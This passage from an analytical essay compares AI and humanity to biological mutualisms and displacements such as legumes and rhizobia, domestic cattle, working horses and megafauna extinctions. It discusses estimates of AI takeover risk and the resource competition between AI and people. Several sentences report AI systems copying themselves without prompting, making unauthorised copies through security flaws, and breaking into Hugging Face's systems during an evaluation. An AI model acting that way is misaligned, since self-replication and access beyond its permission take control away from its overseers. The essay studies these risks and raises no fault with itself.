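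Partners may also depend on each other to reproduce. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera*, which make nutrients that plant sap lacks, and a mother aphid passes the bacteria to her offspring. A strain of *Buchnera* that weakened its aphid would leave fewer descendants.

Where partners can leave, the risk of losing each other keeps them cooperative. Reef fish let smaller cleaner fish eat their parasites, and a fish that is bitten by its cleaner can go to a different one next time. Partners that live together can punish each other instead, and biologists have measured this closely in legumes, the plant family that includes peas, beans and clover.

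Legumes get nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, which the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds in return. Making ammonia takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise use to reproduce, so a strain that made less ammonia might spread.

Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans penalize root bacteria that supply no nitrogen. They replaced the air around the root nodules with argon and oxygen, so a normally helpful bacterial strain had no nitrogen to convert. The strain's reproductive success fell by about half, possibly because the plants cut its oxygen supply.

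How a plant treats a strain also depends on what other strains are available. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave pea plants pairs of strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed. The nodules of a strain that fixed nitrogen at about 30% of the normal rate contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when it was paired with a fully effective strain than when it was paired with one that fixed nothing. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, found that the plant compares nodules across its whole root system.

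A mediocre bacterial partner can do well until a better one arrives, then lose out even if its own work stays the same. The plant's punishments keep bacteria useful to it, but they do not protect bacteria it no longer needs.

### How mutualisms break down

Both partners gain from a mutualism if its benefit to each, *b*, exceeds its cost, *c*. That isn't enough to keep them together, because either may have a better option. A partner gains by staying only if:

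b − c > a

Here *a* is the net benefit of its best alternative, such as a different partner or doing the job itself. Suppose a helper provides 10 units of benefit and takes 4 units to support. It is worth keeping as long as the best alternative yields less than 6. If a new alternative yields 7, the helper loses its place even though the benefit it provides and the support it needs haven't changed.

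*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways mutualisms break down: the relationship turns antagonistic, one species switches to a new partner, or one abandons mutualism altogether. Easy access to an outside source of what a partner provides can encourage any of these. For instance, Kiers (2006) found that legumes punished poor nitrogen-fixers more severely when they also received outside nitrate.

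Researchers in Michigan had fertilised six plots with nitrogen since 1989 and left six others unfertilised. After 33 years, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues added microbes from both sets of plots to young clover plants in a greenhouse (*Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, 2026). The plants received no nitrogen fertiliser, so they needed the bacteria for nitrogen. Plants given microbes from the fertilised plots grew 55% less than those given microbes from the unfertilised plots.

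Clover's main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil. A set of genes associated with less benefit to the plant was more than 28 times as common in nodules grown with microbes from that soil. The loss of good partners and the spread of poor ones seem to have done similar amounts of damage. The experiment doesn't show exactly how fertiliser caused these changes. Plants may have restricted poor partners less, or grasses that used the added nitrogen may have crowded out the clover that good partners relied on.

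Over longer periods, mutualism looks much more durable. Most land plants get phosphorus from arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live partly inside their roots. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues reconstructed the history of this relationship from records of 3,736 seed plant species. Most plant lineages had kept it for over 350 million years, and only about 25 lineages had lost it completely and survived.

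Those losses lasted only where plants had another way to get nutrients. Some had switched to different fungi or bacteria, while others caught insects, parasitised other organisms or grew unusually dense clusters of roots. Lineages with neither the fungi nor a substitute had all appeared within the last 30 million years, which suggests that such lineages rarely last. Some plants seem to have lost the fungi first and evolved a replacement later.

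This is good evidence that mutualism can outlast almost any other relationship between species. The inequality predicts this persistence, since few plants ever found a better source of phosphorus. In *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, Chomicki, Kiers and Renner consider a similar prediction, that less dependent partners return to independence more often. A partner that can learn or invent new ways to get what it needs could find a substitute much sooner than a plant. In Mohseni's formal model, mutualism between humans and AI is also unstable when their abilities are very unequal.

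### People and their wild partners

People have found such substitutes for several of their own partners. In parts of Africa, birds called greater honeyguides lead people to wild bees' nests. The people subdue the bees with fire, take the honey and leave wax, which the birds eat. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) says this partnership may be hundreds of thousands of years old but has disappeared from many places within recent generations.

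The Conversation attributes the decline in people's cooperation with honeyguides partly to other sources of sugar and to beekeeping, which removes the need to find wild nests, though some beekeepers in southern Tanzania still use honeyguides to locate beehives. National Geographic reports that guns and motorboats have also made people less reliant on animal partners when they hunt and fish.

Other partnerships ended for different reasons. For nearly a century, orcas in Australia drove whales towards human hunters and shared the catch. According to van der Wal and colleagues, this stopped when European settlers forced the Indigenous hunters off their land. The orcas had not become less useful to those hunters.

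Honeyguides can survive the end of their partnership with people because they also eat insects. They lose a rich food but can still feed and breed on their own. Many species that live more closely with their hosts can no longer do so.

### Mitochondria

More than 1.5 billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another single-celled organism. Its descendants are mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal cells. Nearly all plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells have them too.

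Mitochondria have kept their own membranes, a little DNA and the machinery for making a few proteins, but have lost almost everything else that a free-living bacterium needs. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. The cell's nucleus now holds the genes for more than 1,000 other proteins that mitochondria use. The cell also controls how many mitochondria it has and destroys damaged ones.

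The bacterium that gave rise to mitochondria has an enormous number of descendants, since many human cells contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria. Both partners depend on the cell's survival, which helps explain why the union has lasted. But their interests still differ in some ways. Most plants inherit mitochondria only through seeds. Pollen doesn't pass them on, and in some species they carry genes that stop the plant from making it.

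Even the union between cells and mitochondria can end. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that has no mitochondria, though its ancestors did. It gets energy without oxygen, and it acquired bacterial genes for another essential job that mitochondria usually do. Such cases are very rare, but this one follows the same pattern as the plants that abandoned their fungi.

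### Domestic animals and their wild ancestors

Domestic animals have multiplied with people to numbers few wild animals match. There are roughly 1.5 billion cattle, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and more than 100 million managed beehives. Estimates for dogs range from about 700 million to one billion, compared with perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves, their closest living relatives.

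Ruth Bollongino and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the main group of modern cattle descends from only about 80 female aurochs, which people domesticated in the Near East some 10,500 years ago. Aurochs were large wild cattle that once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa.

The aurochs that stayed wild died out. People hunted them and turned their habitat into farmland, while domestic cattle ate the same grass and may have given them diseases. By the sixteenth century, one of the last herds lived in the Jaktorów forest in Poland. The king reserved the right to hunt them, and local people received tax relief for looking after them. Inspectors counted 38 in 1564 and four in 1602, and the last one died in 1627.

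Domestication thus saved the lineage but not the wild population. The wild ancestors of domestic horses have also disappeared, and there are far fewer wolves than there once were. Serving humans protected the domestic animals but exposed their wild relatives to more competition for land.

Domestic animals also lost much of their control over their own lives. On a modern dairy farm, the farmer chooses which cows breed, usually inseminates them artificially, and takes their calves away soon after birth. Fences limit where the cows can go. A cow can live about 20 years, but farmers usually send dairy cows to slaughter at five or six, when they stop being profitable.

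Breeding decisions can make even a huge population fragile. The United States has about nine million dairy cows, mostly Holsteins, yet almost every Holstein bull there descends through the male line from one of two bulls born in the 1960s. A harmful gene in a popular bull can therefore spread through millions of animals.

Dogs have kept more freedom. Most of the world's dogs roam without close supervision and choose their own mates, but usually live on food that people provide or throw away. Honeybees fall between the two. Colonies can leave a hive and live in the wild, but beekeepers often choose the queens and move hives long distances to pollinate crops.

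### Working horses in the United States

A useful animal's numbers can fall quickly when people find a substitute. Horses are the best-documented example, although their prospects looked encouraging at first.

The 1840 census counted about 4.3 million horses and mules in the United States. Steam railways then spread across the country without replacing horses. Trains brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. Farmers also bought larger machines that horses pulled. During the First World War, farms alone had more than 26 million horses and mules, according to Department of Agriculture figures.

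Cars, lorries and tractors could do the work that trains had left to horses. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode describe the change on farms in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). Between 1920 and 1960, the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 to 4.7 million, while the number of horses and mules fell by almost 90%, to about three million. They declined by nearly 5% a year, slightly faster than Grauer's gorillas have.

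Farmers bred fewer foals, worked their existing animals until they were old, and sold many for slaughter. None of this required them to dislike horses. Keeping horses had become expensive compared with using tractors. In 1915 American farmers used about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the cropland they harvested, to feed horses and mules. With tractors, they could use most of that land to grow food for people or feed for livestock they could sell.

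A horse in 1930 pulled as hard and ate as much as one in 1910, but the inequality had changed because the benefit of its owner's best alternative had risen. The horse's strength, training and long history with people made no difference to that calculation.

Horses survived, though in smaller numbers, because people like them and can afford to keep them. The American Horse Council estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 6.6 million, mostly for riding, sport and companionship. The country went from about one horse or mule for every four people to one horse for every 50. The older figures cover only farms, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

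### The parable of the bees

People who argue from how conflicts settle tell a "parable of the bees". In 10,000 BC, some intelligent bees worry that humans will become powerful enough to wipe them out. Their fear is reasonable but exaggerated, because humans later discover that bees pollinate crops and start protecting the bees. People today might be exaggerating the danger from AI in the same way.

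The parable fits the honeybee. People have carried honeybees to every continent except Antarctica, and the bees remain valuable because most of the crops they pollinate have no cheap substitute for them. Human intelligence also helped the honeybee, because people had to understand pollination before they could value it. This supports the claim that a more capable party may find uses for its neighbours that a less capable one would miss.

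Most of the about 20,000 species of bee get little protection from being useful to people. David Kleijn and colleagues found in 2015 that 2% of the bee species in the regions they studied made almost 80% of the wild bee visits to crops. A farmer who wanted only pollination would have no reason to save most of the others. The rusty patched bumblebee, once common in the eastern and midwestern United States, had disappeared from almost 90% of its range by the time the government listed it as endangered in 2017.

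Large mammals had similar odds. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous land mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they domesticated 14. The parable starts with a species that turned out to be useful, so we can't use it to judge how likely that outcome was beforehand. Its reasoning would also have failed for wild aurochs, which went extinct even though their domesticated descendants, cattle, thrived.

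The parable also ends while bees are still needed. By 1900, horse numbers had grown rapidly for 60 years alongside steam engines, which did part of the horses' work. An intelligent horse could have cited that growth as evidence that machines were good for horses, but it was weak evidence about machines that could do all of the work.

Supporters of the parable also suggest that domestication by AI could be pleasant, since pet cats no longer have to search for food. Some domestic animals do live comfortably. But a well-kept cat and a battery hen both belong to successful species, and their lives differ because their owners want different things from them.

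### The conditions behind each kind of success

The cases differ in what the weaker partner gained and in what protected it.

| Weaker partner | What protected it | Did it survive? | What happened to its numbers? | Did it keep control of its breeding and movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | The host cell could rarely replace them | Yes, but only inside cells | They multiplied with their hosts | No |
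| Honeyguides | They could feed themselves | Yes | They do not depend on the partnership | Yes |
| Dogs | People wanted companions, guards and hunters | Yes | They rose enormously | Partly |
| Cattle | People wanted meat, milk and labour | Yes, but wild aurochs died out | They rose enormously | No |
| American working horses | Their labour, and later affection | Yes | They fell by almost 90% on farms | No |

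The weaker partner's numbers rose where the stronger partner wanted a service from it, had no better source, and could get more of that service by supporting a larger population. A farmer who wants more milk may keep more cows, but someone who wants genetic information from a rare plant may need only a few seeds.

Control depended on whether the weaker partner could live without the stronger one. Honeyguides kept their independence because they could still catch insects when people bought sugar instead of hunting for honey. But they need wild land to catch insects, so their independence lasts only where people leave enough of it.

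## How often displacement happened, and under what conditions

Whether successors usually coexisted with their predecessors depends on which populations we count, and narrower counts give very different answers from broad ones. For example, a forest with 1,000 species contains 499,500 possible pairs. If each species competes with, eats or infects 20 others, only about 10,000 pairs affect each other directly. The other 98% coexist because they barely interact.

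| What we count | What happened |
|---|---|
| Native plants in New Zealand, among 2,069 introduced species | Three documented extinctions |
| Competing pairs of plants or microbes that ecologists have measured | Exclusion predicted about as often as coexistence |
| Families of four-limbed vertebrates in the fossil record | Fewer than 26%, and probably fewer than 13%, could have replaced a competitor |
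| Guam's native breeding birds after the brown tree snake arrived | 13 of 22 eliminated |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more, as *Homo sapiens* spread | 46 of 57 died out |
| Other hominins known from around the time *H. sapiens* spread | All four died out |
| Great apes other than humans | All seven survive, all endangered or critically endangered |

Even among close relatives of *H. sapiens*, the survival rate is 100% for great apes and zero for other recent hominins. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because some are predictions, others are observed losses, and only some of those losses have a known cause.

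### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff's essay *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates the danger from superhuman AI using several *reference classes*, which are sets of past cases whose outcomes serve as a guide to a new one. The essay won a second prize in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest held by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It gives the most weight to the class of species that were much more intelligent than those around them, or that brought some other new ability to a place.

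Freitas-Groff started with the share of large animals that died out after people arrived, and the share of all mammal species likely to die out in the next century. As far as Freitas-Groff knew, no other primate had caused an extinction. Dividing each share by eight, the number of living great ape species including humans, therefore gives the average per great ape species, and dividing by 450 gives the average per primate species. For averages per genus, the divisors are four for great apes and 72 for primates.

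| Share that died out | Humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large animals | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Species of large animals | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Some figures for mammals that people introduced to islands are lower. Each introduced predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

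People took thousands of years to cause most of these losses, so Freitas-Groff used two assumptions about speed to estimate what AI might do in its first fifty years. If AI changes the world no faster than people did, the figures based on human-caused losses fall to roughly zero. If the speed depends on how much computation AI performs, all of the losses could happen within fifty years. The resulting estimates of the chance of human extinction range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. Another part of the essay gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same measure, so these averages are less precise than their decimal places imply.

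The two means differ almost thirteenfold because the estimates range so widely. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates. The geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculated from odds, gives very small estimates much more influence. For example, the three figures for species of large animals have a simple arithmetic mean of 19% and a geometric mean of 4%. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

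The arithmetic mean is the better summary here because the estimates depend on different comparisons. AI may affect us as humans affected other species, or as an average ape or primate did. We should multiply each estimate by the probability that its comparison is the right one and add the results, which gives a weighted arithmetic mean.

Dividing by eight or 450 to allow for the possibility that humans are exceptional is harder to justify. Freitas-Groff supports making some adjustment by quoting Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. However, gorillas and lemurs did not arrive with a large advantage over most of the animals around them, so we can learn little from them about a successor that does. If the danger grows with the gap in ability, including many species with small gaps makes the average too low.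 Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans, the exceptional case, are also the most intelligent species, which could mean that AI is more dangerous to people than people have been to other species.

The class also omits some possible cases of displacement. It covers only living primates, so it leaves out *H. erectus*, which may have displaced earlier members of its genus. Freitas-Groff mentions but does not count cyanobacteria, which may have triggered a worldwide glaciation, and burrowing worms, which may have wiped out the soft-bodied Ediacaran organisms more than 500 million years ago.

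A separate calculation estimates the share of resources that a newly capable species takes. It uses figures such as the 50% of land that people use, the 4% of animal biomass made up of people and their livestock, and the 69% average decline in wildlife populations since 1970. After similar adjustments, the estimates for fifty years range from almost zero to 50%, with an arithmetic mean of 5.99% and a geometric mean of 0.0141%. The input figures are rough substitutes for a share of resources, since hunting or disease can reduce a wildlife population by 69% without people taking 69% of its food.

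Freitas-Groff also used other reference classes, including earlier technologies, governments and corporations. Across all the classes, the average estimates were a 0.03–4% chance of human extinction by 2070 and a 16–26% share of human resources that AI would control. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, but the gap between the two estimates fits what happened to apes and domestic animals, which lost control of their future much more often than they died out.

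### Other human species as the reference class

Neanderthals may be a better comparison for people than mammoths are, because AI may compete with people for more of the same resources. A reader of the essay suggested using other human species as the reference class. Its author largely agreed but said the true rate was too unclear to include. The author thought *H. sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 *Homo* species, not counting any that disappeared through interbreeding. That is about 6%, similar to the averages for the wider class, so the author gave the wider class more weight.

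The displacement rate should not be calculated from all 18 species, because most of them disappeared before *H. sapiens* spread across the world and never faced it as a newcomer. The relevant cases are the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the two island species, all now extinct. If *H. sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals, as seems likely, the rate is between one in four and four in four, depending on what happened to the other three.

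Even if all four populations were displaced, that would be weak evidence of a high displacement rate. If each had a 50% chance of displacement, all four would be displaced one time in 16. They also faced the same successor in roughly the same period, so their outcomes were not independent.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares ten cases, using people's machines as the successor in the case of working horses.

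| Predecessor | Niche overlap | Successor's advantage | Did the successor need it? | Speed of arrival | Refuges and breeding | Deliberate protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native plants in New Zealand | Varied | Mostly modest | No | About two centuries | Many refuges | Effect unknown | Almost all survive so far |
| Cyclostome bryozoans | High where colonies met | Moderate | No | Millions of years | Could settle on other rocks | None | Survived |
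| Red squirrels in Britain | High | Moderate, but greater with the virus | No | About a century | Some conifer forests | Some | Lost most of their range |
| Guam's birds | Low | Very large | Not any one species | A few decades | Few refuges | Too late for most | 13 of 22 species eliminated |
| Neanderthals | Probably high | Unknown | No | Thousands of years | Small groups, slow breeding | None known | Died out |
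| Large animals in Australia and the Americas | Mostly low | Very large | As food, but it had substitutes | Centuries to thousands of years | Slow breeding | None known | 73–86% of genera lost |
| Large animals in Africa | Mostly low | Grew slowly | As food, but it had substitutes | Over a million years | Some refuges, slow breeding | None for most of that time | 14% of genera lost |
| Wild aurochs | High with cattle | Very large | No, once people had cattle | Thousands of years | Shrinking forests | For one of the last herds | Died out |
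| Mountain gorillas | Mainly over land | Very large | Only for tourism | Slow, then fast | Two forests, slow breeding | Continuous | About 1,000 survive |
| Working horses in the United States | High: the same work | Large | No | About 40 years | People controlled breeding | Some, from affection | Fell by almost 90% on farms |

Guam's birds and the mammoths had little niche overlap with the species that killed them, so displacement does not require high overlap. Overlap matters most when the successor affects its predecessor only by competing with it.

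In every case of displacement, the successor could live without the predecessor. The competitors of the bryozoans and New Zealand's plants could also live without them, but the bryozoans and plants survived because they had places to live that their competitors did not fill, or because their competitors had only a modest advantage. Most of the species that died out lacked such places, and many bred slowly.

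The best evidence that speed matters comes from large animals, because *H. sapiens* was the successor in every region. Freitas-Groff puts the losses at 62–80% in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. But Europe alone lost 63% of its large-mammal genera, even though earlier hominins had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years. Living with a weaker hunter for that long may not prepare animals for a much better one.

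Ten cases are too few to measure the effect of each condition separately. Six conditions would make 64 combinations even if each were a simple yes or no. Several conditions also occurred together, since people reached Australia and the Americas suddenly, had a very large advantage and hunted animals that bred slowly. People are the only successor known to have tried deliberate protection. It has worked so far for mountain gorillas and failed for aurochs, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it works.

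### Biases in the record

Surviving populations are easier to count than those that disappeared before anyone recorded them. Suppose 100 strong competitors reach new regions, and 60 eliminate a rival within a century. An ecologist who surveys those regions at the end of the century will find only the 40 pairs that still coexist. The fossil record has a similar bias, because it may not show a displacement that took only a few centuries.

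The evidence is biased towards displacement because of which species biologists choose to study. They have studied the brown tree snake closely because it did so much damage, and they would have paid much less attention to an introduced snake that did no harm.

The most serious limitation is that people are the successor in most cases with a large gap in intelligence. The 57 species of very large plant-eaters show how different animals fared against people, but they all faced the same successor, so they provide only one example of how a highly intelligent successor behaves. Studying more species that people harmed would not show whether a different successor would do the same.

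### Designed systems and evolved species

Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking the estimates based on species are too low for AI, partly because AI might improve itself, but notes that they could be too high because people may be able to design AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger version of the second point. It argues that animals seek control because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas developers select AI for usefulness. This favours systems that please their users, even to the point of flattery, over systems that try to dominate them.

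In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop this argument in response to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI selfish. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich describe AI as domesticated. They also argue that commercial competition need not make AI more dangerous, since airlines became safer while competing for passengers.

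Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could select AI for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding AI can go wrong even while people control it. Developers have to judge a complex AI by its outward behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Breeders of farm animals were also not trying to make them more intelligent. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three researchers warn that selecting AI for greater cognitive ability may weaken human control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised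 copies by exploiting security flaws. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection favours no helpful behaviour if people cannot direct rewards to helpful AIs accurately enough.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and argues that programmed goals are narrow targets with no drive for self-preservation behind them. Boudry's earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that chess computers became far better than any person without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only play chess, while the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's evaluation could do much more. They broke in even though people controlled which models to develop.

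Boudry expects that people could contain even feral AI, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. That is generally true of species with a long shared history, but not of the brown tree snake or the rosy wolfsnail. Boudry accepts that human hunters were also an exception, but notes that those hunters faced large, unintelligent animals, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs. Such allies, which mammoths lacked, would be a real advantage for people, provided that they remained loyal and were at least roughly as capable as the feral AIs.

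Many displacements in nature and industry did not require a drive to dominate, so AI might displace people without one. Engineers designed tractors to be useful to farmers, and the number of working horses still collapsed. Similarly, an AI that faithfully serves its owners protects other people only if its owners want it to.

Unlike horses, which had no influence over the adoption of tractors, people can influence which AI systems are built. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which AI systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. As AI systems take over more of the design work, the traits of later systems will also depend on how successfully earlier ones design and spread their descendants. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes measurable thresholds for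 deciding when an AI deployment has become capable enough of evolving that regulators should control its replication.

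## Do AI and people need the same resources?

A population can compete with the people who supply it. American working horses, for example, took up cropland that farmers could have used to feed people. Richards and colleagues argued in *Noema* that AI does not compete with people, partly because people supply its energy, materials and chips, but that dependence does not rule out competition.

### Where their needs meet

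| Resource | What AI needs it for | What people need it for | Where they compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running and cooling computers | Homes, hospitals, industry | Wherever supply is tight |
| Land | Data centres, power plants, mines | Food, housing | Mostly near cities so far |
| Fresh water | Cooling, making chips | Drinking, farming | In some dry areas |
| Minerals | Chips, wiring, batteries | Wiring, vehicles, appliances | World markets |
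| Chips and memory | All computing | Phones, cars, medical equipment | World markets |
| Capital | Building all of the above | Houses, factories, schools | Financial markets |
| Food, oxygen, a mild climate | Not needed | Survival | Only indirectly, through land and pollution |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. This includes both AI and ordinary websites and storage. It was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). Data centres' consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and consumption by those built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

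Data centres take up little land, but generating their electricity can take much more. A large solar farm produces an average of about 10 watts per square metre of land. At that rate, supplying every data centre in 2025 would have taken 5,500 square kilometres of solar farms, an area slightly smaller than Bali and equal to about 0.01% of the world's farmland. If consumption kept doubling every five years, as the IEA projects up to 2030, the solar farms would need as much land as all of today's farmland in about 65 years. Nobody can forecast growth that far ahead, but the share may not stay small.

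AI developers also want some of the same places as people. The IEA found that 19 of the 21 very large AI data centres it looked at in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many will use far more power than the nearby city once they are complete.

For now, AI companies compete mostly with each other for chips, money, and a type of fast memory that the IEA expects to be scarce until at least the end of 2027. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. Niche overlap is lower when a population mainly limits itself, so these shortages keep the overlap between AI and people low. If manufacturers ended the shortages, electricity and land would become the main limits on AI, and the overlap would rise.

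The comparison with two species is also loose at present, because data centres serve human customers. When a data centre raises a household's electricity bill, the household is competing with other people who want to use AI.

### Effects on electricity bills

The clearest measurements of this competition come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plant owners for having capacity ready in future years. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the auction price rose elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Partly as a result, Illinois households now pay 29–50% more for their electricity supply than they did two years ago. Sherman, who writes for the Citizens Utility Board, a group that campaigns for lower bills, names data centres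 as the main reason for the high auction prices, but so does PJM's independent market monitor. The monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

Data centres have a smaller effect on total costs. In August, Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (2026) reported that PJM's wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion. Data centres accounted for about $5 billion of that total, and the increase was about $18 billion, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

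Some of the cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

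The IEA points out that where a grid has spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower everyone's costs by sharing the expense of power plants and cables. But where supply is short, households are at a disadvantage. Most of a data centre's costs go on computer hardware and only a small part on electricity, so its operator can accept a price increase that would hurt a poor family.

Unlike red squirrels, households compete under rules that people write. In August, PJM proposed that from June 2027 large new users that had not arranged their own capacity would lose power first during heatwaves and cold snaps. The plan still needed approval from federal regulators and would leave states to decide who pays (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). Ireland increasingly requires large new users to build near power plants, and Singapore has temporarily stopped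 new connections. As long as governments can enforce such rules, data centres cannot take electricity from people simply by using more of it.

### The case for moving to space

AI might use vastly more energy without taking it from people, because less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early neural network researcher, has long expected AI to go where the energy is. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he said AIs would realise that Earth's "thin film of biosphere" holds only a small part of the resources within their reach, and that the rest are in space.

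In February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 30 to 36 months, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's company SpaceX sells rocket launches, so it would profit if other companies believed this.

Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, reaches a similar conclusion from Gause's experiments. It starts with competition for land. Solar panels that power AI would occupy ground that people could farm, so people could be "paneled out." Bardi expects two things to prevent this:

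1. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived. Bardi estimates that 30–40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people, including much of its forests and cloudy coasts.
2. A panel in orbit receives about seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on Earth, because it has no night or clouds. AI would therefore expand into space instead of covering land that gave it less energy.

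Bardi compares the resulting boundary to a treeline, above which grass survives because trees cannot grow there. But Bardi acknowledges that solar panels still produce some electricity in cloudy regions. People would therefore be safe on their side only while AI had somewhere better to expand. In Bardi's scenario, AI mines most of the remaining minerals, and a smaller human population lives with simpler technology, partly by recycling the ruins of its cities. This would count as coexistence, but many people would consider it a disaster.

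Supporters of separation also say that different minds want different things. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* notes that machines do not need oxygen or organic food, and that bacteria kept many of their old niches after plants and animals evolved. But populations with different goals can need the same resources. A wheat farmer and a golf course owner, for example, both need level ground and water.

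Schmidhuber describes AIs spreading "from the biosphere" through the solar system and then the galaxy. But the factories that build the first rockets, solar panels and mining machines would have to be on Earth, which already has roads, power lines, refined metals and concentrated ores. AI could therefore need Earth most while it was preparing to leave. Waste heat might eventually give it a reason to go, but computers can work at temperatures that would kill people, so the planet could become too hot for us first.

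### The cost of leaving Earth alone

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to the argument that the solar system is large enough for AIs to leave Earth alone. If superintelligent AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collected by only about 4.5 ten-billionths, the fraction of the sky that Earth covers as seen from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a billionaire then worth $170 billion, for $77. He argues that being able to afford the $77 easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it.

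This refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because space is large. The size of space could still matter if an AI cared slightly about people. An AI willing to give them a millionth of its energy could provide more than 2,000 times the sunlight Earth receives. Yudkowsky replies that the AI's caring, rather than the size of space, would then protect people, and that nobody knows how to train an AI to care.

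The share of resources an AI would give up by sparing Earth would also change over time. Farmland covers more than a third of the world's ice-free land, so an AI confined to Earth would give up a large share of its possible sites by leaving farms alone. The share would fall to less than a billionth only after the AI had built an enormous industry in space. A slight concern for people might be enough to protect them then, but not at the beginning.

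An AI might also want very little. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI went off to live on one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Persistence helps with difficult tasks, and a single very ambitious AI could use up the resources that all the modest ones had left. This is a good reason not to rely on every AI being modest, but it is weaker evidence that persistence at a task leads to unlimited demands for resources. Yudkowsky's example of persistence, the chess program Stockfish, competes for every pawn but takes nothing outside the game.

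### Comparative advantage and the cost of food

Another hope is that people could pay for what they need by trading with AI. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. An example with made-up numbers shows how this would work with AI and where it could fail.

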